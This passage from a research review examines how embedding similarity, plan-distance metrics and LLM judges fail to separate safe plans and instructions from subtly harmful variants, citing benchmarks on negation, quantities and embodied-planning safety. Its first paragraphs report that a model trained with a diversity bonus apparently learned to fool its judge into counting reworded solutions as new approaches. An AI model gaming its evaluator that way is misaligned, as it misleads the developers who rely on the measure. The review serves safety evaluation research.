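| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 |

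GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge in the first two rows and fewer in the other three. For the model trained with the 1/√n bonus, GPT-5.2 counted 38 per cent fewer approaches than for the untrained model, but Qwen counted only 18 per cent fewer. This is probably because the model learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge mistook for different approaches, which is easier than finding a new approach and earns the same bonus.

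Lee and colleagues tried this on only one small model, so other models may respond differently. The result also does not rule out using a judge to group finished candidates, because the model that wrote them was not trained using that judge. But it shows why a developer who trains a model with one judge should measure the effect with another. With the smoothed bonus, accuracy on olympiad problems was 29.4 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent under GRPO, and the Qwen judge counted more approaches. A developer who checked only those two measures would have concluded that the training worked.

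## Does embedding distance notice reversals and changed quantities?

Solutions that use different approaches usually differ in many words, but two instructions can differ by a single word and require opposite actions. A writer can insert "not", weaken "must" to "should", change 5 milligrams to 50, or delete "if the copy is intact" without changing the rest of the sentence. A faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. A score based on wording will therefore tend to place the altered instruction closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

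Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, take a long sentence from US federal regulations which states that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98. The same can happen with short sentences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally.

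Contrastive training explains part of this, because it mostly rewards shared topic. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, add a geometric reason. If the embedding of a sentence must stay close to the embeddings of the things it mentions, the best place for it is roughly their sum, rescaled to length 1:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ [e(x₁) + e(x₂)] / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

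An idealised encoder that only adds up word vectors would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding, because a sum is the same in either order. Real encoders keep some information about order and negation, and only careful tests can show how much.

### How a test set can make encoders look backwards

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) points out that the sentence pairs in standard similarity benchmarks often share few words. Good results on these benchmarks therefore do not show how an encoder handles two sentences with nearly identical wording. A developer might test this by checking whether the encoder places faithful paraphrases closer to the original instruction than it places reversed versions.

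Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why it is misleading to compare reversals with full paraphrases. A typical reversal had a word overlap (Jaccard similarity) of about 0.72 with the original, while a full paraphrase had about 0.06. The test therefore changes both meaning and word overlap, so a low score could come from how the encoder handles either one.

In an invented example, an encoder's similarity score is 0.5 plus half the overlap, minus 0.1 if the meaning is reversed. If every reversal has an overlap of 0.72 and every paraphrase has an overlap of 0.06, the reversals score 0.76 and the paraphrases score 0.53. Every reversal scores higher than every paraphrase, so the AUROC is 0, even though the encoder lowers the score of every reversal. If the paraphrases also have an overlap of 0.72, they score 0.86, and the AUROC rises to 1.

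Real encoders came close to the first of these results. Frias compared ten high-overlap reversals with ten low-overlap paraphrases in each of two tasks, using nine encoder configurations. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of task and encoder configuration, and at most 0.04 in the rest. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that embeddings represent negation backwards.

Frias nearly published such a conclusion based on an early comparison, in which reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases. Once overlap was similar in both groups, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

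The unbalanced test is still useful for predicting failures in practice. People often reverse an instruction with a short edit and restate it with a long one, so software that compares texts will process many pairs like these. The test measures how a threshold would perform on them, but it doesn't establish whether the embedding contains the information needed to do better.

### Eighty pairs with overlap held equal

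Frias used a two-by-two design to separate the two effects. One task concerned whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other whether a rewritten instruction kept its constraint. Each task had ten original sentences, and each original had four variants, one for every combination of decision (same as the original or opposite) and word overlap (high or low). This made 80 pairs of an original and a variant, ten for each combination in each task. Frias matched the overlap without consulting any encoders, so the choice of sentences could not favour any of them.

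An invented set for the server shows the design. The original is "Delete the old records only after the copy passes its check."

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Delete the old records only once the copy passes its check. | Keep the originals until you have verified the backup. |
| Opposite decision | Delete the old records even before the copy passes its check. | Wipe the originals now and verify the backup later. |

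The nine configurations came from seven encoders, two of which Frias ran with two settings each. Frias calculated how well each configuration separated same from opposite decisions among pairs with similar overlap. The AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of 0.74 on the first task and 0.73 on the second. One configuration, from a working system, scored 0.535 and 0.440, about as good as guessing.

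As a control, Frias measured how well the encoders separated high from low overlap, and every configuration scored at least 0.975. This was easy because the gap in overlap was deliberately wide. With a narrower gap, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, so the encoders still followed wording, though less closely.

The most important comparison for grouping is between a reversal and a paraphrase that both share most of their words with the original. The two strongest encoders, from the bge and mxbai families, had an AUROC of about 0.90 on the hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraints, so they placed the paraphrase closer to the original about eight or nine times in ten. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Still, encoders did clearly better than guessing in eight of the 18 such comparisons, which is hard to reconcile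 with the view that embeddings ignore negation.

An encoder can rank similar pairs well without there being one threshold that works for all pairs. In the invented formula above, the best threshold is between 0.76 and 0.86 for pairs with an overlap of 0.72, and between 0.43 and 0.53 for pairs with an overlap of 0.06. A threshold of 0.81 rejects every low-overlap paraphrase, and a threshold of 0.48 accepts every high-overlap reversal. With the real encoders, the best threshold shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 from one level of overlap to the other.

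Frias scored each threshold by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of same-decision pairs it accepts and the share of opposite-decision pairs it rejects. A threshold that accepts every pair scores 0.5. Each of the two thresholds in the invented example scores 0.75, even though the encoder correctly ranks pairs that have the same overlap. Frias tested five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and vendor advice, with all nine configurations on both tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525.

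### What existing filters let through

Frias also tested a check used in a working system, which raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original fell below 0.60. It raised no alarms on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. One edit changed an order to "withhold the study drug" from participants with chest tightness into an order to "administer" it, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

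The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it flagged nothing. The lowest similarity for any harmful edit was 0.832, far above the threshold. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, and a threshold high enough to catch the drug reversal could also have flagged some of them. Even thresholds chosen using the test answers never reached a balanced accuracy above 0.58.

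The AUROC in the table is how often the encoder placed a harmful edit further from the original than a faithful rewrite. The second set of edits came from a separate session that had no access to the first set or the code.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

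Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings, but here they were much worse at detecting weakened obligations and changed quantities. Part of the difference may come from wording, because the edits and rewrites were not matched for word overlap, and changing "must" to "should" alters very little text. The ranking still matters in practice, because an administrator who reads that someone "should" check the copy may reasonably skip the check when time is short.

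LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models, has the filter most similar to a tool that removes duplicates from a short list. It treats documents as redundant when their similarity exceeds 0.95 and keeps only one. When two documents disagreed, the filter dropped one of them between 20 and 90 per cent of the time. The reader then sees one instruction, with no sign that another document contradicts it. In a related test, an answer grader from another toolkit, LlamaIndex, accepted 42.5 to 85 per cent of wrong answers at its default threshold of 0.8.

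Frias examined the developers' tests for four such components. None of them included a pair of texts with nearly the same words but opposite decisions, so the tests could not have revealed the problem.

The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Each cell has only ten pairs, one annotator assigned the labels, and one model generated the texts, which were mostly short instructions about software and medicine. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end and ran the toolkit components on the study's own texts. These limits matter less for the finding that the deployed check failed, because every harmful edit scored at least 0.23 above the alarm threshold.

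### Negation in larger tests

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 sentences with controlled edits. The software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and generates a new sentence from the changed graph. An NLI model then discards any new sentence that does not clearly contradict the original. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98 per cent.

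The researchers also had a paraphrase of each original. The table shows how often the encoders gave the edited sentence a similarity score to the original at least as high as the paraphrase's.

| Edit | Encoder misled |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added or removed | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped, as in "the snake bites the tiger" | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.7% |

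The low figure for removed details offers limited reassurance, because the test probably contains few omissions of the kind that matters most for the server. The NLI filter was set to discard pairs without a clear contradiction, and a plan that omits the check on the copy does not contradict one that includes it.

These results also support Frias's point about overlap. Li, Michail and colleagues took their paraphrases from two collections. In the first, the paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals, and in the second they shared far fewer. On a score that combines accuracy and AUROC, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 on the first collection to 0.56 on the second, so a developer who tested it only on the first would have had little reason to distrust it. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

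Cao found a similar error rate by adding simple negations to sentences from a standard similarity benchmark. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation 77 per cent of the time on average. For pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they placed the negation closer slightly more than half the time, so an encoder may treat a negation much like a rough paraphrase. Even the error rate of about one in four for near-equivalent pairs is too high for a filter that hides options without telling the reader.

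### Numbers and units

Quantities make a cleaner test than ordinary sentences because people can calculate the distance between two quantities. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 encoders short phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". For each phrase, they checked whether the encoder correctly ranked other quantities by how close they were to it. On average the encoders ordered 68 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the best reached 75 per cent.

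The mistakes often reflected how the number was written. Two common encoders placed 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3, whether the unit was metres, kilograms, litres or seconds. Larger models did not help. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter encoder ordered 68.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and its 0.6-billion-parameter version ordered 69.4 per cent correctly.

Unit conversion was unreliable too. An ideal encoder would give "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" a similarity close to 1 and keep it there for larger amounts, but neither of the two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely did so. Software could therefore wrongly merge a plan to keep backups for 3 days with one to keep them for 30 days, or wrongly separate a plan to wait one hour from one to wait 60 minutes.

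Numbers are harder to detect inside a sentence. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20 per cent stake and the other a 5 per cent stake. On average, thirteen encoders placed the right answer closer to the question only 54 per cent of the time. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56 per cent and smaller ones 51 per cent.

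Accuracy depended on the format of the number, averaging 62 per cent for numbers such as 0.8 and 50 per cent for four-digit integers. One encoder, NV-Embed-v2, reached 74 per cent on the first kind. An encoder trained further on financial text did no better than its base model.

Deng, Duan and colleagues tested the effect of surrounding words by putting every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and comparing neighbouring numbers. The similarities clustered near 1, but were more spread out without the sentence. Removing the context from the questions also generally raised accuracy. A dosage or retention period in a plan of several hundred words would probably affect the embedding even less.

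The finance questions are artificial, and they require the encoder to match "over 15%" to 20 per cent as well as detect a change. Neither study tested whole plans that differ in one quantity. For such plans, a developer can use software to extract the numbers, convert the units and compare the results directly, instead of relying on the encoder.

### Changing the encoder

The poor scores could mean that the embedding lacks the information or that the cosine fails to use it. For negation, the embedding contains at least some of the information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared the text embeddings of "X" and "not X" for many concepts in models that match text with images. Adding "not" moved the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different concepts.

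Cao tried to use this information without retraining the encoder. The method takes sentences that each have a paraphrase and a negation, and calculates how much each coordinate contributes to placing the paraphrase closer than the negation. It then gives coordinate k the weight

wₖ = exp(a·vₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a·vᵢ)

Here vₖ is the coordinate's average contribution, scaled so that the largest is 1, and a controls how strongly the weights differ. With a = 2, the most useful coordinate gets 7.4 times the weight of one that contributes nothing.

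On new sentences from the same benchmark, the weights raised the share of paraphrases placed closer than negations from 77.3 to 81.9 per cent, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only one point. Cao also tested the weights on a harder collection that combines negations with opposites, where the encoder must find the one correct paraphrase among three sentences. Accuracy there rose only from 58.6 to 61.0 per cent. When Cao learned new weights from 200 examples of the harder kind, accuracy rose by about 15 points. The original weights therefore help only a little with new kinds of negation, and a developer would need labelled examples similar to the texts being grouped.

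Reweighting helps less with quantities. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model on the differences between embeddings, so that some coordinates could count more than others. On held-out phrases, the share of pairs ordered correctly rose only from 66.9 to 68.4 per cent.

Retraining the encoder produces larger changes. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They trained the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to move the negated versions away from the original and the hedged versions towards it. Training lowered the similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85.

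Retraining raised the encoder's average score on four negation benchmarks, three of them built by other teams, from 32 to 54. One benchmark, NevIR, has pairs of questions that differ in negation, with a matching document for each question. An encoder must choose the right document for both questions in a pair, and random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The original encoder succeeded on 8 per cent of pairs, probably because it often chose the same document for both questions. The retrained encoder succeeded on 41 per cent.

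Retraining lowered the encoder's score on general clustering tests from 43.7 to 36.9 and its score on document retrieval from 43.1 to 35.8. Ralev and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained four encoders to reject negations, swapped roles and reversed spatial relations. Retrieval on new collections fell by 8 to 9 per cent for three of the encoders and by 40 per cent for the fourth. The similarity of negated and spatially reversed sentences dropped clearly, but the results for swapped roles were less definite.

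These losses may matter less for grouping a short list of candidates than for a search engine. Retrieval tests measure how well an encoder finds texts on the right topic, and candidates sampled for one request already share a topic. But none of these experiments grouped such candidates, so a developer would need to test this.

Truong and colleagues count "I will probably go to school" as similar to "I will go to school", and their list of hedging words includes "should". An encoder trained this way might place "You should check the copy" even closer to "You must check the copy". Changing "must" to "should" was already one of the edits that the deployed check handled worst. Frias mentions this training data as something a repair could build on, but it may make the encoder worse at detecting weakened obligations.

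### Repairs on text from another session

Frias tested three repairs that a developer might try first. The first replaced the deployed encoder with mxbai, one of the two strongest in the balanced test. The second combined cosine similarity with word overlap, using a rule fitted on the 80 balanced pairs, so that two pairs with the same similarity could get different decisions if their overlap differed. The third replaced the embedding with an NLI model. The table shows their scores on the two sets of edits, where 0.5 is chance.

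| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The second repair is the most instructive failure because Frias had predicted that it would work. In the first set, faithful rewrites shared fewer words with the originals than harmful edits did, with average overlaps of 0.33 and about 0.65 respectively. In the second set, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so wording and meaning were related differently. A team that tested the rule only on the first set would have adopted a filter that did little better than chance on the second.

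The second set has only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful ones, and the NLI model's confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the result does not show that NLI models fail on instructions in general. Still, it shows that a good score on a developer's own examples is weak evidence that a repair will work on anyone else's.

Comparing two texts directly is more promising than improving the single embedding of each. Ralev and colleagues kept the embedding as a first filter, then calculated the similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other. A common rule that adds up each token's best match failed because a near-copy has a good match for almost every token. A small neural network trained on the whole grid of similarities separated altered sentences from originals much better. Its training and test sentences came from the same generated collection, so its performance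 on other kinds of text is unknown.

A general language model can also read both texts. On NevIR, Llama-3-8B chose correctly for 74 per cent of the question pairs without extra training, compared with 41 per cent for the encoder that Truong and colleagues retrained. Kersting and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human labels on whether regulations supported or contradicted an answer. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.986 on the 84 per cent of cases it decided, while a cosine score had an AUROC of 0.685. The judge had an easier task because it read the relevant regulation, while the cosine method had to find a matching passage among 1.5 million.

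A judge looking for false merges only needs to directly compare outputs that share a cluster. If embeddings put eight of the twelve server plans in one cluster, the judge could check the 28 pairs inside it rather than all 66.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that stores answers to business questions and reuses them when a new question matches. The system uses embeddings to find a candidate match, then runs further checks that reject it if the questions differ in an important respect, such as the region, the time period or a negation. In a test with 200 questions, 146 should not have matched a stored question, including 30 reversals. The embedding threshold alone would have accepted all 146, but the checks rejected every one.

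The system also missed 7 of the 54 true matches because their wording differed too much for the embedding filter. In a short list, this would mean a few repeated options but fewer hidden ones, which is usually a good tradeoff. The 200 questions all came from 50 hand-written examples, so the system could still miss a kind of difference that nobody had thought to check.

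## Comparing plans by their steps, consequences and risks

An embedding is computed from a plan's text, so rewording the plan changes the embedding even when the steps stay the same. Automated planning, a branch of AI, avoids this problem because its plans are formal objects. A planning problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

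Planning researchers also want to offer people a few different plans, because a program often doesn't know what the user prefers. They have therefore developed several ways to measure how much two plans differ.

### Distances between formal plans

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, define three such distances. The simplest treats a plan as a set of actions. If A(p) and A(q) are the action sets of plans p and q, the distance is

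d(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

This is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, with actions in place of words.

The same formula works for causal links, which connect an action that makes a fact true to another action that needs that fact. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans share the actions a₁ and a₂, but one also contains a₃ and the other a₄. They share two of four actions, so their action distance is 0.5. Together, the plans contain seven different causal links. Four of these involve a₃ or a₄ and each appears in only one plan, so the causal-link distance is 4/7, or about 0.57.

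A state-based distance compares the facts that hold after each step:

d(p, q) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [1 − |pᵢ ∩ qᵢ| / |pᵢ ∪ qᵢ|]

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the sets of facts that hold after step i of each plan, and k is the number of steps in the longer plan. The shorter plan stays in its final state until the longer one ends. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans share no actions, so their action distance is 1, but their state distance is only 0.5 because they pass through similar states. A stricter version counts every missing step as a full difference and gives 13/18, or 0.72.

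A formal plan lists its actions, but computing the states it passes through requires a simulator, and identifying its causal links requires a formal description of each action's preconditions and effects. A plan in ordinary prose provides none of this directly, although a language model could extract a list of steps from it.

### The server plans by steps and by states

The table shows how far each plan for the full disk is from "archive, check the copy, delete". The state distance depends on whether the originals exist, a copy exists, the copy has passed its check, and the disk has free space. For the plan with an email, it also depends on whether the team knows. The last two plans are not among the original twelve.

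| Plan | Distance by actions | Distance by states |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, delete | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Delete | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Add storage | 1 | 0.72 |
| Compress logs | 1 | 0.72 |
| Archive, check, delete, email the team | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Delete, archive, check | 0 | 0.89 |

When plans are compared by their actions, dropping the check gives a plan at distance 0.33 from the checked plan, and deleting without an archive gives one at 0.67. Adding storage is at distance 1, although it puts no records at risk. A filter based on this distance would merge both dangerous variants with the checked plan before it merged the safe alternative. It would also give an extra email nearly as much weight as a missing check. Deleting the originals first leaves nothing to archive, but the distance is 0 because the actions are the same.

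The state distance corrects some of these mistakes. It detects the wrong order, is barely affected by the email, and places the bare deletion further away than added storage. But of the other four kinds of plan in the original twelve, the unchecked archive is still the closest to the checked one. Adding storage and compressing logs lead to the same listed facts, so the distance between them is 0 even though only one costs money. The formula also gives every fact equal weight, so losing the only copy of the records counts no more than failing to tell the team.

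The distance between two plans' steps therefore doesn't measure how much the plans differ in risk, and comparing states helps only if someone has listed the facts that make a plan risky. A formal description can deal with the missing check more directly by requiring a checked copy before deletion. The unchecked plan is then invalid, so the planner never returns it.

### Padding, reordering and swapped trucks

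Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, argue that these distances also lack a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. They propose measuring how surprising one plan is to someone who already knows the other, which they estimate with a file compressor. Two plans are close if they take little more space compressed together than one does alone. In their experiments, each measure had strengths and weaknesses. Compression would probably not help with the missing check, because a plan with one step removed contains almost nothing new.

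A planner designed to produce plans with a high action distance can also pad them with unnecessary actions. In *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014) tested a planner that used differences between actions to guide its search. It produced 1,848 plans for eight problems about moving crates, but only 54 were unique once the researchers discounted padding and reordering.

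Their uniqueness measure gives no credit to a pair of plans if one contains all the actions of the other. This works when the extra actions are pointless, but in the server example it would also give no credit for adding the safety check, because the plan with the check contains every action in the plan without it. Roberts and colleagues also recommend that planners prefer shorter plans when seeking variety, which would favour leaving the check out.

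Action distance can also exaggerate small changes. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, compare two 15-step plans that differ only in which truck they use. Nine steps mention the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 distinct actions and have a distance of 0.75. Two other plans deliver crates in different orders but have a distance of 0 because they contain the same actions.

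Abdelwahed and colleagues propose comparing plans by when they achieve each part of the goal. This treats the two truck plans as identical but separates the two delivery orders. In *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, Bryce also warns that plans with different structures can mean the same thing. Bryce compares plans by the landmarks they satisfy, which are conditions that any successful plan must meet. Both methods focus on reaching the goal, so they could miss side effects that are not part of it.

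### Counting behaviours along chosen dimensions

A developer can instead choose which differences matter. Coman and Muñoz-Avila did this for a strategy game in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* (2011). Their attribute-based distance was 1 if two plans used different types of unit to attack and 0 otherwise. They generated sets of four plans with this distance and with an action distance, then ran every plan in the game and recorded its score.

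Across five game scenarios, the sets based on unit type produced an average of 3.2 different scores out of a possible four, compared with 2.3 for the sets based on actions. The action distance also tended to add unnecessary steps. This evidence is useful because the researchers ran the plans and measured the results. However, they chose an attribute they already knew affected the score, and a developer may not know which attribute determines the danger of a new plan.

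*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to several attributes. The developer chooses dimensions and divides each into a few values, creating a grid in which each cell is one behaviour. The diversity of a set of plans is the number of cells it occupies. After finding a plan, the planner rules out that plan's cell, so the next plan must have a different behaviour.

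In one example, robotic rovers collect soil, rock and images, and the dimensions are the order of collection and the number of rovers. One set of three plans scores 0.81 for variety of actions and 0.47 for variety of states, while another scores 0.55 and 0.29. Although the first set has higher distance scores, it contains two behaviours and the second contains three, so the first offers fewer of the choices the developer cares about.

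The dimensions determine whether this helps with risk. Suppose the administrator divides the twelve server plans by whether they cost money and by what happens to the old records (they stay in place, or the plan leaves a tested copy, an untested copy or no copy). The plans then fill five cells, one for each kind of plan. If the administrator divides them only by number of steps, they fill three cells, and deleting the records without a copy shares a cell with adding storage and compressing logs.

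Nguyen and colleagues use attributes in another way when they know roughly how the user values them. Each plan has a time and a cost, and its total is

V = w × time + (1 − w) × cost

where a lower total is better and w is the unknown importance of time. In an example with seven plans, three are enough to include the best plan for every possible w. Another plan, which takes 10 units of time and costs 12, is never the best, even though no single plan beats it on both attributes. As with the value of a short list, a plan earns its place by being best in some case. Danger could be a third attribute, but only if someone can put a number on it.

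### How small a change can make a plan dangerous

Recent benchmarks test whether language models produce safe plans for household and other robots. For *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 12,279 tasks in a formal planning language. Each task specifies which actions cause harm under which conditions, but the model receives only the conditions, such as a child near the table. A program then runs the model's plan and counts it as safe only if it reaches the goal without triggering any danger.

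The tests ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4 per cent of them, but its plans were dangerous on more than 28 per cent. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, and 81.4 per cent of its workable plans were safe. Newer models may do better. The tasks also show how safe and dangerous plans differ.

A typical task takes about five actions, and the safe plan needs one more than the dangerous one. If the safe plan adds a sixth action to the same five, the action distance is only 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. In one task, the dangerous plan has a robot add salt to a dish without first checking how salty it is. A longer plan is not always safer, because sometimes the extra step is the dangerous one, as when a robot reheats food that is already at the right temperature.

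The distance between a safe plan and a dangerous one can also be large. When a robot has to put down a knife near a child, the dangerous plan is to move to the table and put the knife on it. The safe plan is to move to the table, open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. The plans share one of their five distinct actions, so their distance is 0.80. Without a child nearby, both plans would be safe, but the distance would still be 0.80. Risk depends on the situation as well as the plan, so a distance calculated only from the plans cannot measure it.

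*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recorded what went wrong in each failed plan. One part of the benchmark contains 402 ordinary household requests with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper. A simulator executed plans from 13 models and assigned each failure to one type. The table shows the percentage of all plans with each type of failure for the five models with the most detailed results.

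| Model | Missing step | Wrong order | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.00% | 0.00% | 55.25% |
| GPT-4o | 33.25% | 1.50% | 58.25% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 29.50% | 2.25% | 63.75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.50% | 5.25% | 73.75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.25% | 6.75% | 79.25% |

Missing steps account for 46 to 62 per cent of each model's failures. Not all of these failures are dangerous, since the simulator also counts plans that can't continue because they skipped a necessary action. Wrong order is much less common but can be just as serious, as when a robot turns on a stove before removing flammable packaging. The action distance is usually small when a step is missing and zero when the steps are in the wrong order.

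*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, averaging about 22 steps and 12 potential hazards. About seven of the hazards, such as a stove left on, arise after the task is complete. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2 per cent of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time, but it completed only 78.2 per cent of the 243 long tasks safely. The other eight models stayed below 65 per cent. This suggests that models often recognise a danger in a single action but still fail to avoid it in a long plan, which is a reason to have a judge inspect each step of a finished plan.

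None of the three benchmarks measures embeddings, so they do not show how often an encoder places a safe plan close to a dangerous one. The earlier embedding experiments do not show this either. Frias tested harmful edits to short instructions, but did not compare the distance between whole plans with the difference in their risks or side effects.

The tasks from Zhang, Qu and colleagues could be used for such a test because each comes with a safe and a dangerous reference plan. Researchers could write both in ordinary prose, along with a second safe plan, and check whether the encoder places the two safe plans closer to each other than to the dangerous one. They would need to match the pairs for word overlap, as Frias did.

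### A proposal for grouping plans by attributes

A system could make a short list of plans by first separating them by their attributes, then using embeddings to remove repeats. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tested similar parts separately, but none of the studies described here tested the whole procedure on sampled plans.

1. For each plan, a language model fills in a form with four questions: what does the plan touch, can someone undo it, who bears the harm if it fails, and what permissions does it need? The model answers "unknown" if it cannot tell.
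2. Software puts two plans in the same group only if their answers match.
3. Within each group, the software uses embeddings or entailment to merge plans that differ only in wording.
4. The short list shows a representative of each group beside the member that a judge rates as most dangerous.

For the server, the form might look like this:

| Plan | Touches | Can someone undo it? | Who bears the harm? | Permissions |
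|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, check, delete | Old records | Yes, from a tested copy | People who need the records | Write to the archive, delete records |
| Archive, delete | Old records | Only if the copy works | People who need the records | Write to the archive, delete records |
| Delete | Old records | No | People who need the records | Delete records |
| Add storage | Hardware | Yes | Whoever pays for the disk | Spend money, change hardware |
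| Compress logs | Log files | Yes | People who read the logs | Change log files |

The checked and unchecked plans differ only in the third column, but the software still keeps them separate, however similar their embeddings are. The three storage plans have the same answers, so the software can merge them and free two places on the list. Requiring matching answers prevents the software from merging plans that differ on a question someone thought important, but it does not prove that the merged plans are decision-equivalent.

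Showing the most dangerous plan in each group protects against differences that the form misses. Suppose the software still puts all eight plans that archive or delete old records in one group. The administrator would see "archive, check the copy, delete" as the representative and "most dangerous plan in this group: delete without a copy" below it, and could see that the plans were wrongly merged. This adds one line per group, which the reader can skip when the two plans are nearly identical.

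The judge should rank plans by their most serious possible harm, because averaging over all the answers could hide one disastrous answer among three harmless ones. Farag and colleagues offer some evidence that language models can rank harms by severity. Two models rated the severity of 41 household hazards, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. People then compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels, and the majority agreed with the models' order on 28 of them. Ranking whole plans could be harder than ranking single hazards.

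The administrator's approval should apply only to the plan on the screen, even when the group member judged worst looks harmless. The judge may have picked the wrong plan, so another member could be more dangerous than either plan shown.

### Evidence from comparing texts by attributes

*GENIE* (2026) describes a method that compares stories by features such as plot and setting. A language model writes questions about each feature and answers them for every story. The method scores how unusual a story's answers are compared with those of about 3,400 others. To test it, the researchers changed one feature at a time in 100 stories and separately paraphrased the stories.

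The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each change moved the score for that feature and the story's average cosine distance from the others.

| Change | Feature score | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Point of view | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 |

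Cosine distance responded about twice as strongly to a paraphrase as to a change of plot, while the feature scores hardly responded to a paraphrase. The paper still classes cosine distance as robust to paraphrase, because the scores before and after paraphrasing passed a statistical test of equivalence. The NoveltyBench classifier did worse, responding more strongly to a paraphrase (0.69) than to any change of feature, though its developers trained it on much shorter texts.

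These results support asking about each attribute separately, but they apply only indirectly to grouping plans. The scores measure how far a story is from many others, so they don't show how close an original is to its edited version. Some edits also changed more than the intended feature, and nothing in a story's plot corresponds exactly to a plan's risk of losing records.

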